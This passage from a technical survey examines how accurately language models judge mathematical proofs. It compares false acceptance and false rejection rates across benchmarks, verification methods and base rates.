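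Training on the Lean-based labels may teach a verifier to reject sound steps. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 in each class to be correct and justified. Many of these were sound steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons.

Training a model to solve problems did not make it a better verifier. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained another copy of the 4B model on problems with final answers, and its success rate on such problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. Its score on their own proof-checking benchmark only went from 48.2 to 48.3, and its scores on all four outside benchmarks fell.

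Some of the measured benefit of training comes from better formatting. The untrained 4B model had a balanced accuracy of 37.1% on Hard2Verify's whole solutions, below the 50% it would have got by always giving the same verdict, probably because many of its answers were unreadable and counted as wrong. Training on the Lean-based labels raised the score to 72.8%. Yet Pandit and colleagues, with their own prompt, measured 77.6% for an untrained Qwen3-8B. Formatting can't explain why the model scored 9.7 points higher on this benchmark after training on the Lean-based labels than after training on PRM800K's, because both training runs taught it the same format.

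Formatting problems also distort comparisons between model sizes. After training, the 8B model scored lower on Hard2Verify than the 4B model, but 9% of its answers were unreadable, compared with 2% for the 4B model. On readable answers alone, the 8B model scored 74.7% and the 4B model 75.1%.

Training can also make a model reason for longer, so the effect of training is hard to separate from the effect of reasoning effort. *RefCritic* (2025) trained two critic models by reinforcement learning, and they reached average balanced F1 scores of 68 and 77 on ProcessBench. During training, the average length of their critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 in the first model and from 3,000 to 8,000 in the second.

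FARE-20B is a version of gpt-oss-20B trained on 2.5 million examples. In the first-error task on Hard2Verify, it located more errors than gpt-oss-20B at low effort, but it also rejected 23.8% of correct solutions, compared with 9.5% for gpt-oss-20B. Judging by the computation that Zhou and colleagues report, its answers were also about 50% longer. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B located more errors than FARE-20B, even without the extra training.

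*AdvancedMathBench* trained a 35B verifier by reinforcement learning. A second model rewarded it for analyses that agreed with the experts', not only for correct verdicts. The final system runs the verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. It reached an F1 score of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5's score on the same proofs at its highest effort.

Requiring all eight runs to accept a proof makes sense when the goal is to keep flawed proofs out, but it can also mean rejecting many sound ones. If each run wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs and the runs erred independently, the system would reject 34% of them, but it would reject only 5% if all eight runs objected to the same proofs.

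## Verdicts on complete proofs

One wrong step is enough to sink a proof, so a low error rate on single steps can become a high one on whole proofs. Suppose a verifier accepts each sound step with probability a, and its errors on different steps are independent. It will then accept a sound proof of n steps with probability

aⁿ

In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 accepts 94.35% of sound steps, and solutions average 9.3 steps. If its errors on different steps were independent and it accepted a solution only when it accepted every step, it would accept about 58% of fully sound solutions (0.9435^9.3). Pandit and colleagues found that it accepts 85.71%.

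That figure is 36 out of only 42 solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 72% to 93%, but even 72% is well above 58%. Sound solutions may also be shorter than the average for all 200 solutions, but they would need to have fewer than three steps each for independent errors to explain the result. GPT-5's false rejections must therefore cluster in the same solutions.

The prompt requires the model to reject every step that relies on an earlier error, so one mistaken objection can cause several false rejections in the same solution. Many of the 61 sound steps that GPT-5 rejected are probably in flawed solutions, where a false rejection doesn't make the overall verdict wrong.

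A verifier rejects a flawed solution if it rejects any of the steps, even a correct one. GPT-5 catches 78.72% of wrong steps but rejects 93.67% of flawed solutions. The table compares step-level and solution-level results for seven critic models. The third column shows how many sound solutions each model would reject if its errors were independent and every solution had 9.3 steps.

| Verifier | False rejection, steps | False rejection, solutions (if independent) | False rejection, solutions (measured) | False acceptance, steps | False acceptance, solutions |
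|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 42% | 14.3% | 21.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 69% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 9.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.5% | 41% | 11.9% | 38.3% | 20.3% |
| o3 | 4.9% | 37% | 9.5% | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 21% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.7% | 68% | 33.3% | 67.4% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 15% | 2.4% | 85.9% | 79.7% |

Missed errors cluster too. A flawed solution has 4.9 wrong steps on average. If GPT-4.1 missed each one independently, it would accept about 47% of flawed solutions, but it accepted 80%. A model that overlooks an error tends to accept the steps that build on it. Clustering therefore makes verdicts more accurate on sound proofs, and less accurate on flawed ones, than they would be if step errors were independent.

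The labels are a further source of uncertainty. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, re-examined all 200 solutions and changed the labels of five of the 42 sound ones to flawed. A human expert confirmed the changes. One of the five contains the false claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles and no three of them share a corner, every cut must run the whole way across. If we cut a square in half horizontally and then divide only the lower half with a vertical cut, no three rectangles share a corner, but the vertical cut stops halfway. The original annotators missed this error despite three rounds of review.

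With the new labels, GPT-5's false rejection rate on whole solutions would be between 2.7% and 16.2%, depending on how many of the five it had rejected. Its false acceptance rate would be between 6.1% and 9.2%.

### University proofs with expert labels

*AdvancedMathBench* has many more sound proofs, roughly half of its 888, judging by its published error counts. The problems come from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a Chinese student contest. Several leading models wrote the proofs. The researchers dropped proofs that were easy to judge and gave the rest to experts with doctoral-level training.

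The experts kept checking after the first mistake, because a harmless slip often comes before the error that breaks the proof. One proof was meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. The proof fails at step 9. By then it has shown that only a circle can be a stationary point, meaning that small changes to the curve have no first-order effect on its length. Step 9 concludes from this that the circle is the minimum, but a stationary point need not be a minimum. The function x³, for example, has a stationary point at x = 0 but no minimum. The proof first had to show that a shortest curve exists.

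*AdvancedMathBench* counts a proof as sound only if it has no errors, fatal or fixable, so a verifier that passes a proof whose worst error is a sign slip has made a false acceptance. Under this rule, all 11 OpenAI research mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues checked with their own system would count as flawed. The system found mistakes in every one, and experts confirmed them, though the main results all survived correction.

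The next table gives results for nine of the 11 verifiers. The two error rates depend only on the verdict, and the last two columns also depend on the reasons the verifier gave.

| Verifier | False rejection | False acceptance | Balanced F1, verdict only | TNR after reason check | Balanced F1 after reason check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
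| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 33.1% | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 19.2% | 36.9% | 70.9 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.5% | 44.8% | 68.9 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 4.8% | 61.3% | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

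DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest balanced F1 after the reason check, at 65.1. No model in the table keeps both error rates, for accepting flawed proofs and for rejecting sound ones, below 20%. The three models that reject the fewest sound proofs accept more than half of the flawed ones.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A verifier that rejected the proof about circles only because of the sign slip would reach the right verdict but miss the real failure. To detect such cases, the researchers had gpt-oss-120B compare each verifier's objections with the experts' notes. In a test, its comparisons agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

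A rejection gets full credit if it identifies every relevant error and raises no serious false objection. It gets 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses a smaller one or adds a minor false objection, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error. The TNR after the reason check and the earlier figures for doctoral problems are therefore averages of these credits, not shares of proofs.

Checking the models' reasons against the experts' analysis lowers the average TNR by 12.3 points, from 57.5 to 45.2. A correct rejection keeps at least half its credit even when it is badly reasoned, so the drop understates how many rejections had faulty reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs but scored 55.1 after the check, keeping about 75% of its credit. At most about half of its correct rejections can therefore have fully matched the experts' analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 92% of its credit, so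 it was right about the reason much more often, but it rejected far fewer flawed proofs.

Hard2Verify allows only a cruder measure, mislocation, because its step labels show where the first error is but not what is wrong. The published rates imply that Qwen2.5-14B rejected 95 flawed solutions but found the first error in only 22 of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 93 and found it in 38. Qwen's solution-level rate therefore overstates its ability.

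A program can judge many proofs correctly without reading the mathematics. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, using the Open Proof Corpus, a large set of model-written proofs with human verdicts. Their rule accepts a proof only if it contains a row of three dashes and its problem does not contain the word "triangle". It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the sound proofs often separated sections with dashes. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text reached 75%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.

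Rewarding a verifier for good reasons as well as correct verdicts during training seems to improve its verdicts. *AdvancedMathBench* trained its own verifier, a version of Intern-S2-Preview-35B, with and without the reward for good reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the false acceptance rate was 27.9% with that reward and 32.7% without it, while the false rejection rate barely changed. With so few proofs, the five-point difference could be due to chance.

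In the same test, requiring all eight runs to accept a proof raised the share of sound proofs rejected only from 18.6% to 20.6%. If the runs had erred independently, the share would have risen to about 81%, so the runs evidently reject mostly the same sound proofs. The requirement also lowered false acceptance from 23.0% to 15.0%.

### Telling a harmless gap from a fatal one

The researchers sorted GPT-5.5's wrong verdicts by cause. It rejected 95 sound proofs, and they judged it too strict in 94 of those cases. It objected to omitted routine steps, equivalent ways of stating something, or trivial choices of notation. In one example of such an error, a verifier rejects a valid argument about stability because the argument uses a standard approximation without rederiving it.

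GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 flawed proofs. The largest group, 51 proofs, contained an unjustified leap, which is a claim stated without the argument it needs. Another 14 were incomplete, for instance because they left out a case. Only 15 contained a plain calculation error.

The same model objects to trivial gaps and also misses important ones, so it can't reliably tell which gaps a competent reader could fill. Experts don't always agree on that either. Under the annotation guide, a proof counts as flawed even if its errors are fixable, including "small omitted justifications", and another expert might have sided with GPT-5.5 in some of the 94 cases.

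Before training, Intern-S2-Preview-35B made only 17 false rejections but 251 false acceptances. In five of the 17, it interpreted a definition or convention differently from the proof. For example, it rejected a proof for building a certain family of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family.

### One step at a time

Checking each step separately might help if verifiers miss gaps because they read too quickly. Mahdavi and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-120B on 429 competition proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7. They counted a proof as sound if its grade was 6 or higher. The model split each proof into steps, then judged each step in a separate call with that step highlighted. A proof passed only if every step passed.

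Step-based judging raised precision from 73.6% to 89.4% but cut recall (the share of sound proofs accepted) from 78.5% to 36.4%. The false acceptance rates in the table are derived from these figures and the published accuracies, which together imply that about 22% of the proofs were sound.

| How gpt-oss-120B judged the proofs | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, ordinary prompt | 21.5% | 8% |
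| Step by step | 63.6% | 1% |
| Whole proof, strict prompt | 73.8% | 0.4% |

Step-based judging caught nearly every flawed proof, but it rejected almost two thirds of the sound ones. If errors were independent, a false rejection rate of about 10% per step would be enough to reject that many sound ten-step proofs. In Hard2Verify the model labels all the steps in a single response, which may be why its errors cluster more and it rejects fewer sound proofs.

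The last row of the table suggests that the gain in catching errors came largely from strictness. The strict prompt has the model read the whole proof but accept it only if every step is rigorously justified. This prompt shifts both rates in the same direction as step-based judging, and slightly further. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that whole-proof judging works best, but suggest that a more lenient way of combining the step verdicts might help.

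A model that judges a proof as a whole can still accept a wrong one. Mahdavi and colleagues also had GPT-5 check 48 proofs that gpt-oss-120B had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven, or 14.6%. Taking a majority of five verdicts did not eliminate these false acceptances, and neither did providing a correct solution. Some of the proofs came from methods that pick the most convincing of many attempts, which may favour errors that are hard for a model to detect.

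### Rewriting the proof before checking it

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* divides each proof into small, self-contained results, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model checks each result assuming that the others it relies on are correct, and a final call determines which objections matter.

One olympiad solution shows how rewriting a proof can expose a gap. An early result is that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later argument uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the early statement but not the later one. The substitution is easy to miss in a long proof, but the rewritten version puts the exact wording of the early result next to the argument that misuses it.

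GPT-5.4 mini caught a much larger share of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify with rewriting than with direct judging. Rewriting had no consistent advantage in precision, the share of rejected solutions that are flawed. But precision is a poor measure of false rejection on this benchmark, because a verifier that rejected every solution would have a precision of 79%.

Some of the improvement comes from rewriting the proof, not just from checking its parts separately. When the model judged the rewritten proof in one call, it did better than with the original text, though not as well as with the full method. Checking each original step in a separate call, with the whole solution in view, also did worse than the full method.

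The method also helped on the 16 AI-written research proofs. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors that referees had identified when it judged the proofs directly, and 66% with rewriting. With either approach, about three quarters of its objections matched a referee's. Further runs raised the share of errors found to 71% with rewriting but barely changed it for direct judging, which seems to miss the same errors each time. These rates count individual errors rather than verdicts on whole proofs, and the set has only three sound proofs, so it provides little evidence on false rejection.

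### Sound proofs that rely on unstated conventions

Sun goes further and has a GPT-5.4 agent write out each step in full. For every step, the agent must list what it takes from the proof, which outside theorems it uses and why they apply. If it finds an apparent flaw, it must check that the flaw is real before rejecting the proof. The agent also rejects a proof after five consecutive rounds without progress on the remaining steps.

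The table gives average counts over three trials, converted from Sun's reversed terms. To be counted correct on a flawed proof, a verifier had to reject it and point to a faulty step, so the last column may include some proofs that were rejected for the wrong reason.

| Method | Sound proofs rejected (of 11) | Flawed proofs missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.4 in the Codex agent, whole proof | 3.67 | 2 |
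| GPT-5.4 in the Codex agent, sentence by sentence | 2 | 1 |
| Sun's agent | 3 | 0 |

Overall, Sun's agent did no better than the simpler sentence-by-sentence method, which also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The sample is very small, with only ten flawed proofs, and a verifier that misses 26% of flawed proofs in general would still catch all ten about one time in 20.

The agent rejected all three sound proofs because of conventions that the proofs did not state. One proof concerns a subgroup of a Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists assume that such a group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it faithfully. The general definition doesn't require this, so the agent did not assume it and could not complete the argument. When Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, the agent accepted the proof.

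The other two proofs divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem describes only as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have a zero on its diagonal, and then the division fails. The matrices used in this field have positive diagonals in practice, and the experts had read the problem that way. The agent's objection is correct for the problem as written, and it counts as a false rejection only if a reader may assume that the diagonal entries are positive.

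Sun reports that a simpler method also did better than all four. Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to find any flaws or significant gaps, judged all 21 proofs correctly. The problems and discussions of them were public, and Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included some of this material. The same concern applies to GPT-5.4, although Sun discarded runs whose logs showed direct exposure.

### Setting a limit on false rejections

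Methods are hard to compare when each reduces one kind of error by allowing more of the other. Nie and colleagues, who developed OSVerify, avoid this problem by fixing a maximum false rejection rate and measuring how many flawed solutions still pass. They reason that sound solutions to hard problems are rare, so discarding one is a serious loss.

OSVerify divides a solution into up to four parts, then looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full solution in view. It then examines each suspected error 16 times, each time classifying it as nonexistent, minor or substantial. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one error receives, and OSVerify rejects solutions whose score reaches a chosen cut-off.

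The table shows false acceptance rates when the system may reject at most 5% of sound solutions. The baseline is a vote in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times.

| Test set | Sound / flawed | Model | Vote of 16 | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 / 58 | gpt-oss-120B | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| | | GPT-5 mini | 41.9% | 17.1% | not tested |
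| Hard2Verify, relabelled | 37 / 163 | gpt-oss-120B | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| | | GPT-5 mini | 17.1% | 14.3% | not tested |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 / 59 | gpt-oss-120B | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| | | GPT-5 mini | 57.4% | 40.0% | not tested |

OSVerify has the lower false acceptance rate in every row, though the improvement for GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify is small. FirstProof-Eval, a set of research problems, is the hardest. Even with the trained second stage, the system accepts more than a third of the flawed solutions in that set.

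Combining the two approaches gave the lowest false acceptance rate on Hard2Verify. Nie and colleagues used the pseudo-formal method to find possible errors, then had gpt-oss-120B examine each one. This accepted 7.4% of flawed solutions when no sound ones were rejected, and 5.6% when up to 5% of sound ones could be rejected.

These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose each cut-off on the solutions they were testing. With so few sound solutions, a 5% limit also means allowing one or two false rejections. For Putnam100, they ran a fairer test with gpt-oss-120B, setting the cut-offs on 100 other sound solutions. With a target of at most 5% false rejections, OSVerify rejected two of the 50 sound solutions and accepted 13 of the 58 flawed ones, or 22.4%. The vote of 16 had to accept every solution, because at least two of the 100 sound solutions had been rejected by all 16 votes,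 which made even a unanimous rejection too unreliable to act on.

Training the second stage helped most on Putnam100, where people wrote all the sound solutions and language models wrote all the flawed ones. Much of the training data came from the same competition, again with official solutions as the sound examples, so the model may have learned partly to tell whether a person or a model wrote a solution, as the rule about dashes did. Training did not help on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both kinds, though Nie and colleagues attribute this to the first stage having already reached its limit. On FirstProof-Eval, where people wrote only 17 of the 94 solutions, training reduced false acceptance by about four points.

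## How many accepted solutions are flawed

The share of accepted solutions that are flawed depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all solutions checked that are flawed.

Pandit and colleagues' Hard2Verify set has 158 flawed solutions and 42 sound ones, so if a model accepted every solution, 79% of those it accepted would be flawed. GPT-5 accepted 10 flawed solutions and 36 sound ones, so 22% of those it accepted were flawed. GPT-4.1 accepted 126 flawed solutions and 41 sound ones, so 75% were flawed.

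Bayes' rule does the same calculation with rates instead of counts, which makes it possible to change the base rate.

flawed share of accepted solutions = (base rate × false acceptance rate) ÷ (base rate × false acceptance rate + (1 − base rate) × TPR)

The top line is the share of all solutions that are both flawed and accepted. The bottom line adds the sound solutions that the verifier accepts, so it covers everything accepted. For GPT-5 on Hard2Verify, the formula gives

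(0.79 × 0.0633) ÷ (0.79 × 0.0633 + 0.21 × 0.8571) = 0.22

If only 10% of the solutions were flawed and GPT-5's error rates stayed the same, the result would be

(0.10 × 0.0633) ÷ (0.10 × 0.0633 + 0.90 × 0.8571) = 0.008

So the same verifier could be wrong in more than one in five of its acceptances or in fewer than one in 100. The table gives the flawed share of accepted solutions for five verifiers at three base rates, calculated from their solution-level rates on Hard2Verify.

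| Verifier | 10% flawed | 50% flawed | 79% flawed (Hard2Verify) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8% | 7% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3% | 10% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2.5% | 19% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 45% | 75% |
| Accept everything | 10% | 50% | 79% |

GPT-4.1's acceptances at a base rate of 10% are more reliable than GPT-5's at 79%, largely because 90% of the solutions GPT-4.1 checked were sound to begin with. The ratio of a verifier's TPR to its false acceptance rate measures what the verifier contributes. GPT-5 is 13.5 times as likely to accept a sound solution as a flawed one, and GPT-4.1 only 1.2 times. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by this ratio, whatever the base rate. With GPT-5 and a base rate of 10%, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 122 to 1.

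As flawed solutions become rarer, a verifier's acceptances become more reliable and its rejections less so. GPT-5 rejected 154 solutions on Hard2Verify, and only six of them were sound. If only 10% of solutions were flawed, sound ones would make up 58% of its rejections at the same error rates.

The 22% for GPT-5 is uncertain because it comes from only 46 acceptances. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 12% and 36%. The figure also depends on the labels. If GPT-5 accepted all five solutions that Nie and colleagues relabelled as flawed, 15 of its 46 acceptances (33%) were wrong.

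Error rates can also change with the base rate. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, which lowers the base rate, but its mistakes are harder to catch, which raises the false acceptance rate. The 10% column is therefore probably too optimistic when the base rate is low because a strong model wrote the solutions.

### Experts check the proofs that models accepted

Experts can read the solutions a verifier has accepted and count how many are flawed. Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) did this for research mathematics in *LemmaBench*. They took lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a main theorem, from papers posted in the last week of August 2025. A language model added the definitions and assumptions that each lemma needed to make sense on its own. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote proofs, and each model judged its own proofs.

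About 240 of the 376 lemmas passed a check for being self-contained. Mathematicians who review for journals read 10 to 20 accepted proofs per model, 44 in all. The last column below is calculated as the share of proofs accepted times the share of accepted proofs that the mathematicians found flawed.

| Prover and verifier | Proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that experts confirmed | Accepted but flawed, as a share of all proofs |
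|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.3% | 83% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 67% | 2.3% |

Between 17% and 33% of the accepted proofs were flawed, although the models accepted very few flawed proofs. If at least half of all the proofs were flawed, as the low acceptance rates suggest, no model had a false acceptance rate above 5%. So few proofs were sound that a few mistakes made up a large share of what the models accepted.

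All three models passed flawed proofs at about the same rate, but experts confirmed a smaller share of the proofs Gemini accepted. This may be because Gemini wrote fewer sound proofs, not because it was a worse judge. The samples are too small to be sure. If the experts read 15 of Gemini's accepted proofs and confirmed 10, the true share of sound proofs could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%.

Peyronnet and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable judges, but one in every three to six accepted proofs was flawed, and a user may not find that reliable enough. The study gives no false rejection rate because its experts read only accepted proofs.

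The researchers repeated the test with newer papers and models, but experts have not yet checked the results. In the April 2026 batch of 120 lemmas, GPT-5.5 accepted 49 of its own proofs, or 40.8%. The researchers expect experts to confirm at least as large a share of the accepted proofs as before. A better prover produces a smaller share of flawed proofs, which would make acceptances more reliable if the verifier's error rates stayed the same.

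The verifiers disagree too much for all of them to be reliable. Of 120 proofs written by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 accepted 79 and GPT-5.5 itself accepted 49. They therefore disagreed about at least 30 proofs, and one of them was wrong each time. If GPT-5.5 was right in every disagreement, at least 38% of the proofs Gemini accepted were flawed. If Gemini was right in every disagreement, GPT-5.5 rejected at least 30 sound proofs.

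### Stricter judging

Peyronnet and colleagues also had models judge each step and accept a proof only if every step passed. GPT-5.5 accepted 25 of its own 120 proofs this way, compared with 49 when it judged them as wholes. For Gemini 3.1's proofs, the number it accepted fell from 37 to 10. In an earlier batch of 358 lemmas, from February 2026, GPT-5 accepted 55 of its own proofs step by step and 106 as wholes.

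Accepting fewer proofs does not necessarily lower the share that are flawed, because the stricter method also rejects sound proofs. No expert has checked the proofs that passed step-by-step grading, so their flawed share is unknown and cannot be compared with the 67% to 83%. Acceptance rates again varied widely between models. Across proofs by three generators in the February batch, GPT-5 accepted 6.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 15.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 26.2%.

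The stricter method can reject a proof over an error that does not affect its argument. GPT-5 did this with a proof about group actions, which describe how a group of symmetries moves the points of a space. The proof included a false remark about a neighbourhood of a point. In terms of distance, the remark amounts to claiming that if two points each lie within 1 unit of a third, they lie within 1 unit of each other, when they could be almost 2 units apart. The proof never uses the remark, so deleting it would leave the argument intact. GPT-5 included this in its verdict but still failed the step, and therefore the proof. Gemini and Claude accepted the proof.

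Peyronnet and colleagues count this rejection as unwarranted. Hard2Verify's annotators, who recorded every error, however minor, would have marked the step wrong and the proof flawed. The share of accepted proofs that are flawed therefore depends on the grading standard as well as on the verifier and the base rate.

### Newer judges and open problems

The most recent comparison of models with experts is *Ramanujan Challenge Results* by Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026). They invited the public to prove formulas for constants such as π. Mathematicians rated the submitted proofs as correct, partial or having major issues, and Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also each rated 137 of them.

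In 7.1% of their verdicts, the models called a proof correct when the experts had not. That is a share of all verdicts, so it is neither a false acceptance rate nor the flawed share of acceptances. The published figures do set a lower limit on the latter. The experts' most common rating covered 39.4% of the proofs, so at most 39.4% were correct. Even if the models had accepted every correct proof, the flawed share of their acceptances would have been

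7.1 ÷ (39.4 + 7.1) = 15%

If some correct proofs were rejected, the share of accepted proofs that were flawed was higher. The experts rated most of these flawed proofs "partial," which can mean a gap that is not central to the argument.

Sorani and colleagues then gave the models summaries of each submission's proof and computer code, with lists of problems and of conflicts between proof and code. This cut the 7.1% to 4.9%, but it also raised the share of verdicts that were harsher than the experts' from 13.9% to 18.0%. The flawed share of acceptances was still at least 11%, and may have fallen by less than the drop to 4.9% suggests. The experts had used AI summaries and a coding agent to help check the submissions, so they may have missed some of the same errors as the models.

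The share of accepted solutions that are flawed can be far higher when correct solutions are rare. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of an AI agent on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and listed online as open. The agent's own verifier passed 212 responses. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed.

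Even so, this verifier may have caught most of the flawed responses. If only those 63 of the 700 responses were correct, and the 12 ambiguous ones are left out, up to 625 were flawed and the verifier accepted 137 of them, or 22%. If it accepted flawed responses at that rate and accepted every correct one, then in a set where 10% of responses were flawed, only about 2% of those it accepted would be flawed. If it rejected any correct responses among the 700, its false acceptance rate would be higher than 22%.

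If a checker never accepts a flawed proof, none of the accepted proofs are flawed, whatever the base rate. For this reason, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires models to write their proofs in Lean, where a program checks every step. Five models each attempted 68 conjectures from open Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%), and the other four settled none.

That leaves 338 failures in 340 attempts. Suppose each failure had instead produced a flawed proof in ordinary language, and a verifier with GPT-5's error rates on Hard2Verify had judged all 340 proofs. It would have accepted about 21 flawed proofs and at most two sound ones, so more than 90% of its acceptances would have been wrong.

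A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so a failure does not show that the mathematics was wrong. Lean also checks only the statement it is given, so it would accept a proof of the wrong statement. Of the 63 correct responses that Feng and colleagues found, 50 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Bloom therefore reviewed the statements that a model had translated into Lean for the benchmark.

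### Choosing the best of several answers

Many people use a PRM only to choose among several attempts at a problem. Song and colleagues tested whether PRMs that judge steps more accurately also choose better. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write eight solutions to each problem. Each PRM scored every step, and they selected the solution with the highest product of step scores. They counted the choice as correct if its final answer was correct.

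They compared the results with PRMScore using Somers' D, which measures whether two rankings agree. It is 1 if both rankings put every pair of PRMs in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and about zero if the rankings are unrelated.

| Verifiers compared | Problem sets | Somers' D |
|---|---|---|
| 7 PRMs (main text) | MATH, OlympiadBench | −0.05 |
| 13 PRMs (appendix) | GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, MMLU | 0.28 |
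| 13 language models as judges (appendix) | 200 problems from each of the same four | −0.15 |

Song and colleagues base their conclusion that the two tests are inconsistent on the correlation of −0.05. Seven PRMs form only 21 pairs, and the two tests rank 10 of them in the same order and 11 in the opposite order. The correlation of 0.28 in the appendix is weakly positive, with about 64% of pairs in the same order. The added problem sets aren't needed to explain the change, because the 13 PRMs have correlations of 0.26 on MATH and 0.22 on OlympiadBench alone.

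Neither figure is very stable. The 13 PRMs all average between 82.6% and 84.4% at choosing answers, so small differences decide their order. The main-text figure also depends heavily on Skywork-PRM-7B, the best of the seven at choosing answers. The figure uses a PRMScore of 65.1 for that PRM, but the same paper elsewhere gives 36.2, which would make the correlation −0.52.

A cut-off could account for a change like that, but it doesn't affect which answer a PRM selects. The PRM only has to score the better solution higher, even if both scores fall on the same side of the cut-off. PRMScore's bias towards lenient verifiers doesn't explain the weak correlation either, since ranking the 13 PRMs by balanced F1 instead gives a correlation of only about 0.08.

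Judging a PRM by the final answer of the solution it chooses also hides the flawed solutions it accepts. Suppose two of the eight solutions reach the right answer, one by sound reasoning and one by two errors that cancel out. A PRM that scores the flawed solution higher still gets full credit. This could happen often on hard problems, since about half of the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH subset have flawed working. A PRM that has learned to predict whether the answer will be right can therefore choose well and still pass many wrong steps. This may be why Math-Shepherd, which was trained on such estimates, had the lowest PRMScore of the 13 but came third at choosing answers.

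Which solution a PRM selects also depends on how its step scores are combined. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which tests PRMs on ProcessBench and on choosing answers to 500 MATH problems, multiplies the step scores for some PRMs and takes the lowest for others, following the PRMs' original papers. The two rules can select different solutions from the same step scores. For example, a sound solution might have 20 steps that each score 0.95, while a flawed one has four such steps and a fifth that scores 0.50. The products are 0.36 and 0.41, so multiplying selects the flawed solution. The lowest scores are 0.95 and 0.50, so the other rule selects the sound one.
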